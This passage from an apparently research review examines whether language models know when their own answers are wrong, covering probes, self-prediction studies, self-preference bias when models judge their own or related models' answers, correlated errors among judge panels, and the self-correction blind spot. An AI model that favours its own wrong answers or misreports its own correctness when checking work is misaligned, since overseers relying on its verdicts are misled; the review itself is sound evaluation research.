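| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

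Qwen3 32B follows the same pattern as the smaller models, except that it has no advantage on Mintaka. In this run, the differences on Mintaka for Gemma and Qwen2.5 were not statistically significant either. Across all factual questions, the best outside probe predicted Qwen3 32B's success slightly better than its own probe did, even though all the other models were much smaller.

### How much is the advantage worth?

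The differences and percentages together give a rough AUROC for the probes on disagreements. For the three smaller models, it was about 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outside probes and about 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own probes, so a probe that reads a model's own hidden states predicts these results little better than guessing. With the best layer instead of the average over layers, the advantage of the models' own probes grows to between 0.030 and 0.081, but their AUROC stays below 0.6.

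Part of the gap probably comes from outside probes being misled, as the probe on B was in the invented example. An outside probe normally gets help from its own model's results, but those results mislead it when only disagreements are tested. Ashuach and colleagues consider whether disagreements are simply harder to predict. They reply that this should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. A misleading signal would also cause this larger loss.

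This means the gap on disagreements overstates what a developer would gain by using the model's own hidden states. The effect doesn't refute privileged knowledge, because an outside probe can be misled in this way only if the hidden states it reads contain information specifically about their own model's success.

The gain is also hard to use. Disagreements make up about a fifth of the factual questions, and a checker can't identify them without already knowing the right answers. It could run a second model and look for questions on which the answers differ, but a difference between two short answers is already a warning, even without a probe. On ordinary questions, which mix agreements and disagreements, the advantage was close to zero or negative for every model except Gemma. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, switching to a much larger model's hidden states helped more.

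So Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Models probably have some privileged knowledge of whether their answers to factual questions are correct, but it makes almost no difference to a checker's overall performance.

### Why facts and not mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues compared the probes at every fifth layer to find where in the network the advantage arises. On factual disagreements, the model's own hidden states had no advantage in the early layers. The advantage became reliable from about layer 10 to 15 and grew towards the last layer. On MATH, it stayed around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K, the outside probes mostly did better. The GSM1K result is less certain because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

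The researchers' explanation is that models retrieve stored facts in the middle and later layers, and different models have stored different facts. Whether a model can recall the opening year of the Varnholm lighthouse depends on what it learned in training, and an outsider can't tell that from the question. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem itself, so any capable model can estimate it by reading the problem.

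On factual questions, much of the signal that predicts correctness seems to be the model's familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on the hidden states. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54 to 75 percent of the original probes' advantage over guessing. They could often predict whether a model would answer correctly with little information beyond the question's subject.

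*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be familiar with a subject and still make false claims about it. A strong association between Obama and Chicago can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. The same association can lead it to say that Obama was born in Chicago, which is false. In both cases the model recalls something it has learned about Obama. But when it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have nothing stored about her.

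To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and looked at the 8,787 it got wrong. For each one, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They classified 1,406 errors as associated and the other 7,381 as unassociated.

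They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe detects errors well when the model has little stored about the subject (unassociated errors), and much less well when the model recalls something false (associated errors). Some of this drop may follow from the definition, since the researchers selected associated errors because they resemble correct answers in one particular way. But the hidden states of associated errors and correct answers also overlapped in other ways. Training the model to decline questions also worked much better for unassociated errors. It learned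 to decline 82 percent of new cases of that kind, compared with 33 percent when the researchers trained and tested it on associated errors.

The last row of the table shows that page views, which require no access to the model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. An outsider who knows that a subject is obscure can guess that a model will probably get it wrong. Inside information would be most useful for detecting associated errors, because neither page views nor the probability of the answer helps with them, but the probe detects these errors only moderately well.

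Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects. In the group of subjects with the most page views, 14 percent of answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. In the group with the fewest, the figures were 1 and 94 percent. So if a user asks mostly about well-known people, a larger share of the errors they encounter will be hard to detect from the model's hidden states.

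### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Researchers have used the same comparison to test whether models can predict facts about themselves other than correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, and trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o.

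This is a much larger advantage than any in the tests of correctness. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its response and then identify the property. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also explain why the method doesn't work for truth. A model can work out that it would answer "1887" and that this is an odd number, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the lighthouse opened in 1887. The advantage also didn't extend to all behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5 percent and GPT-4o scored 76.5 percent.

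Models seem unable to report their own sampling temperature. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They did no better than guessing, and judged their own temperature no better than one another's. Song and colleagues propose that a self-report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than what a third party could learn with the same amount of computation or less. A self-report based on rereading an answer fails this standard if another model of the same size can judge the answer just as well.

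Results are mixed on whether a model can explain its own internals better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained several models to describe the kinds of text that activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3 8B and 74.1 for the best version of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored 77.0, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

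*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models' explanations of their own decisions helped other models predict what they would decide in similar cases. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained why, and other models then predicted its verdict on a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation removed 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. Explanations by outside models that had given the same verdict helped less, even when those models were stronger. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

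The broadest of these tests, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), covers nine kinds of behaviour and includes Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even when a model had seen the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what it did. Its behaviour correlated about as well with its predictions about AI agents in general (0.28) and better with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35).

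One of the nine tests measured how well each model did in different subjects. The models mostly did poorly in the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to a single model. A model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with its results, while the average results of the other models, which can be obtained without asking the model anything, had a correlation of 0.83.

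## Models judging their own answers and those of other models

A company that has several models can choose which of them checks an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the options on 37 open models and nine benchmarks. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the judge, reads the question and the answer, reasons step by step and calls the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared three arrangements:

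- A model judges its own answers.
- A model judges answers by other models in its family, as when Llama 3.1 70B judges Llama 3.1 8B.
- A model judges answers by models from other families, as when Llama 3.1 70B judges Qwen3 8B.

The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so only the text itself could show the judge who had written it.

### Verifier gain

"Positive" here means an answer accepted as correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The main measure is verifier gain:

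verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers (540) and 50 percent of the wrong ones (200). About 73 percent of the 740 accepted answers are right, up 13 percentage points from 60 percent. The table shows variations on this example in which the judge always accepts 90 percent of right answers.

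| Solver's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy among accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 13 points |
| 60% | 80% | 63% | 3 points |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50% | 94% | 4 points |

The gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if software kept requesting new answers until the judge accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate on 144 pairs of solver and judge, and it matched the real improvements better with ten attempts allowed than with three. A judge's accuracy is less useful for estimating the improvement. For example, a judge that accepts every answer from a solver with 90 percent accuracy is itself 90 percent accurate, but it doesn't improve the solver's accuracy.

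### What the three arrangements gained

Most of the comparisons use the 21 post-trained models. On average, gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that answered more questions correctly did not gain more from judging themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

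Post-training had a similar effect. It raised accuracy by an average of 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4 percent for Qwen3 models. In both families, it also made models accept more of their own wrong answers, and they gained less from judging themselves and more from judging other families.

Differences in solver strength may explain part of the pattern for strong models. When the strongest model judges itself, the solver is as strong as any in the study, but most solvers from other families are weaker. Weaker solvers leave more room for improvement, as the last row of the table illustrates, and their mistakes are easier to spot. These differences should largely even out when averaged over all judges, because weak judges mostly face stronger solvers. But they make it hard to tell how much of a strong model's poor result on its own answers comes from judging itself.

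Some pairs from "different" families are also closely related, because the models labelled "DeepSeek" are Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. If anything, this probably makes the difference between families look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by comparing the embeddings of 12 models' solutions to the same problems. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. The gain also fell significantly as similarity rose across the 108 pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. When similarity was measured by the probability that the judge assigned to the solver's text, the gain had a slope of −0.183 across families and +0.043 within them, so the evidence that similarity reduces the gain comes only from pairs in different families.

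### Puzzles and facts

Gains were higher on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT than on common-sense questions, graduate-level science and two parts of MMLU. A judge can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which takes far less work than solving it. Gains were also low on matrix multiplication, which has no such shortcut.

Checking a recalled fact is no easier than recalling it either, since the judge needs to know the fact just as the solver did. A judge from another model family helps only because it may know facts the solver doesn't, so even the best of the three arrangements gained relatively little on factual claims.

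### Bias or an earlier check?

Lu and colleagues interpret their results as a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own. Another possible explanation they give for the small gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models is that these models may already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96 percent of Qwen3 outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek outputs, but in only 1 to 2 percent of outputs by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, checking again will probably find few more.

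The data don't separate this explanation from bias. A reasoning model should accept most of its remaining errors whether it favours its own reasoning or has already checked its answers and missed those errors. Researchers could tell the two apart by preventing a model from checking itself while it answers and seeing whether the gain from a later check returns.

Earlier checking probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Qwen2.5 rarely checks itself while answering, yet post-training still made it accept more of its own errors. Similarity also mattered when the judge came from a different model family and had not seen the answer before. But neither result proves favouritism, since a judge can accept a wrong answer simply because it would have given the same one.

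### Do models favour their own text?

In research on self-preference, a model usually picks the better of two answers to the same question, one of which is its own. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that leading models preferred their own text to text by other models or people. A reader of the paper pointed out that judging an answer implicitly means answering the question again and comparing the two answers. Two runs of one model tend to agree, so the model will often approve its own answer without recognising it as its own.

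A model's preference for its own answer can also be justified, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, with names hidden and each pair shown in both orders. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6 percent of the time. This figure is high because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent of the time on MMLU.

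Those errors occurred on questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, so it might have judged anyone's answers to them badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge still preferred the replacement to the better answer. The table shows the average probability of choosing the wrong answer. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

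| Judge and benchmark | Its own wrong answer | Other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 28.5% | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. With the control, seven of 11 models still significantly favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU, but only two did on MATH500. The effect was large for the biggest models on MMLU, but they made few errors there, so each of the first two rows is based on fewer than 60 questions.

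Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only answers from other models that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent, though less precise, so agreement with the mistake doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining effect. They suggest that post-training may give a model a persuasive style that it also responds to when judging.

The control helps to interpret the ownership effect Jin and colleagues found with medical images. Their comparison did not require the wrong answers to be the same, so the effect may reflect mistakes the judge would repeat as well as any bias toward its own style. Both cause the same problem for a developer, because the judge accepts a wrong answer.

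Some newer models show little favouritism towards their maker's work. In *The Quiet Bundling*, a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. In another test, Anthropic told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this raised that model's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. These tests measure bias towards a label or a company, and a model without that bias can still repeat its own factual errors.

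Judges can also favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, the judge favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings.

### Outsiders that make the same mistakes

An outside judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the solver's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, versus the 33 percent expected from random choices among three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, versus an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

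Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. A model that always repeats its answers would accept all its own errors. Now suppose the judge is a different model, which is wrong on half of the questions the solver got wrong. If it picks the solver's wrong option on 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong, it accepts 30 percent of the solver's errors. If it chose at random among three wrong options, it would accept about 17 percent. Shared mistakes therefore reduce the different model's advantage over the solver as a judge, but most of that advantage remains.

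Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used strong models' answers to grade other models. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they marked shared errors as correct. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

Agreement on wrong answers can be even higher in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote didn't show which one.

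Several studies convert the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) to choosing the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) to labelling product data.

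| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

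When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

These studies disagree about how much it helps to use a judge from another company or family. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Among the strongest judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The advantage that Lu and colleagues found for judges from other families may therefore be smaller among the best current models, although Hossain and colleagues didn't test models on their own answers.

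Wrong reference answers may explain some of the agreement between strong judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, so they made few errors. If even a few reference answers were wrong, all three judges would tend to disagree with them, and each case would count as a shared error.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less correlated but can also reduce accuracy. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. Yet a vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

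### When self-judgement holds up

In some tests, a model reviews its own work about as well as another model does. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in a new session without the original conversation, and other models reviewed them too.

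Claude's F1 was 28.6 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1 with the same prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller outside model, scored 27.0. Thirty documents are too few to rule out a moderate difference between Claude and GPT-5.4. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because it compared keywords in each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English.

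Although the totals were similar, Claude did better on code (40.7 against 29.8) and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (40.7 against 24.5). One review by each model together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining the models.

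The test also removes the main difficulty of self-judgement, because Claude had inserted the errors on purpose and did not believe them. Cohen and colleagues had found that ChatGPT caught more of its deliberate falsehoods than of its sincere errors, and the same may apply here. Song's result suggests that a model can review its own writing reasonably well when it knows enough to recognise the errors, but it doesn't show that the model can catch false claims it would make again.

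Self-checking can also help when a model knows the relevant facts but combines them badly. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a second pass of self-checking consistently improved scores. The paper attributes many of the first-pass errors to inconsistencies between parts of an answer rather than missing legal knowledge. It does not compare self-checking with an outside judge.

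More rounds of checking may achieve little when the model misjudges the question itself. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers to medical-image questions over five turns, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, the models ended up accepting wrong answers to 67 to 96 percent of the questions they had first answered wrong, and corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

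However, outside judges can reject true claims. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 percent of the correct steps in its own mathematical solutions but only 85 percent of those in GPT-5's. In Song's experiment, the outside reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms. A keyword search linked 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, including 136 claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

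## The same error presented as the model's own or as the user's

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't recheck what it wrote. Comparing different judges can't separate these explanations, because the judges also differ in knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) instead compares each model with itself. It places the same error either in the model's own reply or in a user's message and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer.

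### How the test works

Chat software labels each turn in a conversation with a role, such as user or assistant. The label doesn't guarantee who wrote the text, so a researcher can write words into the model's turn and let the model continue from there.

In an example from Tsui's paper, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted error is "The answer is 3." Tsui put the error either at the start of the model's reply or at the end of the user's message, after which the model began a new reply. When the error was in its own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the error was in the user's message, the model told the user that the answer is 2.

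If a model corrects the user's error, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply. Tsui calls the share of corrections that are lost when the error moves to the model's reply the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On one set of school math problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5 percent of the time when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.655 / 0.974, or 32.8 percent.

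Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large when the difference between the two correction rates is small. On the hardest set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1 percent of the user's errors and 2.0 percent of those in its own reply. That gap of 16 percentage points gives a blind spot of 88.9 percent. On the easiest set, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 57 points (99.7 against 42.7 percent) but a smaller blind spot of 57.2 percent.

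### Results on planted errors

Tsui built three datasets. SCLI5 has trivial questions with wrong answers that are either off by one or the wrong choice between two numbers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into the solution of each school math problem and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has harder problems with wrong solutions originally produced by language models, though not by the models being tested.

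The main experiment tested 14 open models, from Qwen2 7B to DeepSeek V3, none in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The table shows the average share of problems they answered correctly.

| Dataset | Problems | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
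| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. Models varied widely, even on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3 32B corrected 0.4 percent. Four of the models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8 percent on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects. Among closed models, the blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui couldn't run the test on most closed models because users can't write the beginning of those models' replies.

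Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently have corrected most of these errors without new information. Because every item in the benchmark starts with a wrong answer, the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

The two conditions differ in turn structure as well as apparent authorship. A model that finds an error in its own reply can stop writing, while a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of starting a new turn.

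The blind spot is easy to remedy when a claim is already finished, because anyone can copy the claim into a new message, as P(True) and cross-examination already do. It is therefore mainly a problem for models that are supposed to correct themselves as they write.

### Mistakes the models really made

The main limitation is that the errors were planted. Placing a mistake in a model's turn tests how the model responds to the role label, but the model might never have made that mistake itself. The 2026 revision of the paper therefore includes a test on natural errors, in which Tsui showed each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters its own wrong answers as if a user had written them.

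The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own errors. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 7B corrected about 4 of its 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B about 14 of 130. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 6.4 percent of its own errors, compared with 89.5 percent of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they appeared in the user's message. Part of that gap arises because the model's own errors included some on harder problems. When two sets of competition problems are excluded, it corrected 12.5 percent of its own errors, which is still far lower.

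A model can have a large blind spot even if it corrects few mistakes in a user's message. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes and corrects none of them in its own replies, but corrects 8 when they appear in a user's message. The formula gives 1 − 0 / 0.08 = 1, a complete blind spot, even though moving the mistakes to the user's message fixes only 8 of them. The formula leaves out the other 92 because the model can't correct those in either position.

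Few cases with planted errors drop out in this way, because the models can solve most of the problems. Natural errors occur on problems the model failed to solve, which is the selection effect again. So some natural errors remain because the model doesn't recheck its work, and most of the others probably remain because it can't solve the problem.

Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. A model might be able to produce the right answer but still agree with the user, or produce it only on a second attempt. Larger models might catch more. Tests with planted errors may also understate how leniently models judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate code more favourably when it appears in their own turn, especially if they actually wrote it.

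### Commitment and second thoughts

A model can make claims it would reject if asked about them separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. For example, a model that wrongly says a number isn't prime may then invent factors for it. When asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

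These rates are far above Tsui's 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models were different, but the type of mistake probably explains more of the gap. A model that makes a false claim to defend its earlier answer may well have the correct information, which asking separately can bring out. Asking separately helps much less when the original answer was wrong because the model lacked the fact.

Asking a model to review its answer can also make the answer worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 200 questions from each of the first two tests and 100 from HotpotQA, which it answered from memory. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

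| Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA (common sense) | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Some of the smaller differences could be chance because there were so few questions, but reviewing never improved accuracy unless Huang and colleagues supplied the correct answers. GPT-3.5, which they also tested, changed more right answers into wrong ones on GSM8K than the other way round. They conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

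This doesn't contradict the benefit of "Wait" on Tsui's benchmark, where every answer starts out wrong, so a review can't change a right answer to a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so a review could fix at most 9 answers and make as many as 191 wrong. A developer who adds "Wait" to ordinary answers, most of them right, is closer to the situation in the table.

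### Proposed causes

Tsui's main explanation is that models rarely see corrections during post-training. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in eight training datasets. In the five ordinary ones, the median example contained none. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. Such text is much longer, though, and "But" often introduces something other than a correction, so the counts alone are weak evidence.

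A training experiment is more convincing. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent. On GSM8K-SC, the model went from correcting 1.9 percent of the errors in its own reply to correcting 36.3 percent. Its correction rate for the user's errors fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which accounts for part of the reported drop in the blind spot on that dataset, from 97 percent to 35. If that rate had not fallen, the blind spot would still have dropped to 44 percent. More than 98 percent of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. But the experiment used only one small model.

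Another possible cause is in the model's hidden states. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two gives a direction associated with the role. Tsui then shifted the hidden states along this direction, towards the user's side, while the model processed an error in its own reply. The table shows how often two models then reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC at the largest shift tested.

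| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply, no shift | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Shift in a random direction | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Shift towards the user's side | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Error in the user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

The shift therefore causes some corrections, but it recovers only part of the difference. It also worked on PRM800K-SC, although the direction came from GSM8K-SC. On SCLI5, it had no clear effect on Qwen, whose blind spot there was already small. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so the word must work mostly in some other way, which Tsui does not explain.

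Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that the role label matters more than the word "Wait". They inserted a false intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the false result in a user's message, as a calculator's output or as an entry in the system's memory. They kept only problems where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and subject.

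In ten of the 12 combinations, the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the error rose by 23 to 93 percentage points when the researchers repeated it under an outside role. In mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7 percent of cases when it also appeared in the memory. A reminder alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the error inside Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning raised its rejection rate by only 6.7 points.

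The final answers, however, changed little. The two models in the 70-billion-parameter class already reached the right answer in 70 and 77 percent of the math problems, often by reworking the problem without mentioning the error. Being asked to check was apparently enough to prompt this. Silent correction is fine for a user who wants only the answer, but a fact-checker needs the model to flag the false statement.

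The experiment doesn't settle how "Wait" works, because Chen and colleagues put the word in the user's message, where it made little difference for Qwen2.5 72B, while Tsui put it at the end of the model's own reply. A model may also accept a claim from an outside role without checking it. Qwen2.5 72B's rate of adopting false results rose from 3.3 to 70 percent when it was told to treat the memory as true without verifying it.

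Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account. They treat an error as a disturbance in the hidden states and multiply the matrices that describe how each step of writing passes it on. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some persist or grow otherwise. According to the paper, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" works if the relative size of its effect on the hidden states exceeds this threshold:

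(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The account has serious problems. For Llama 3 8B, the paper estimates ρ at 1.31, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so even a word with no effect would pass. The paper calls the threshold "vacuous" in this range, the only range where the theory predicts a blind spot. It then explains the success of "Wait" using a ρ of 0.95, at which the theory predicts no blind spot. The theory also assumes that an outside error enters as fixed text while an internal one arises as a disturbance, but Tsui inserted both as fixed text.

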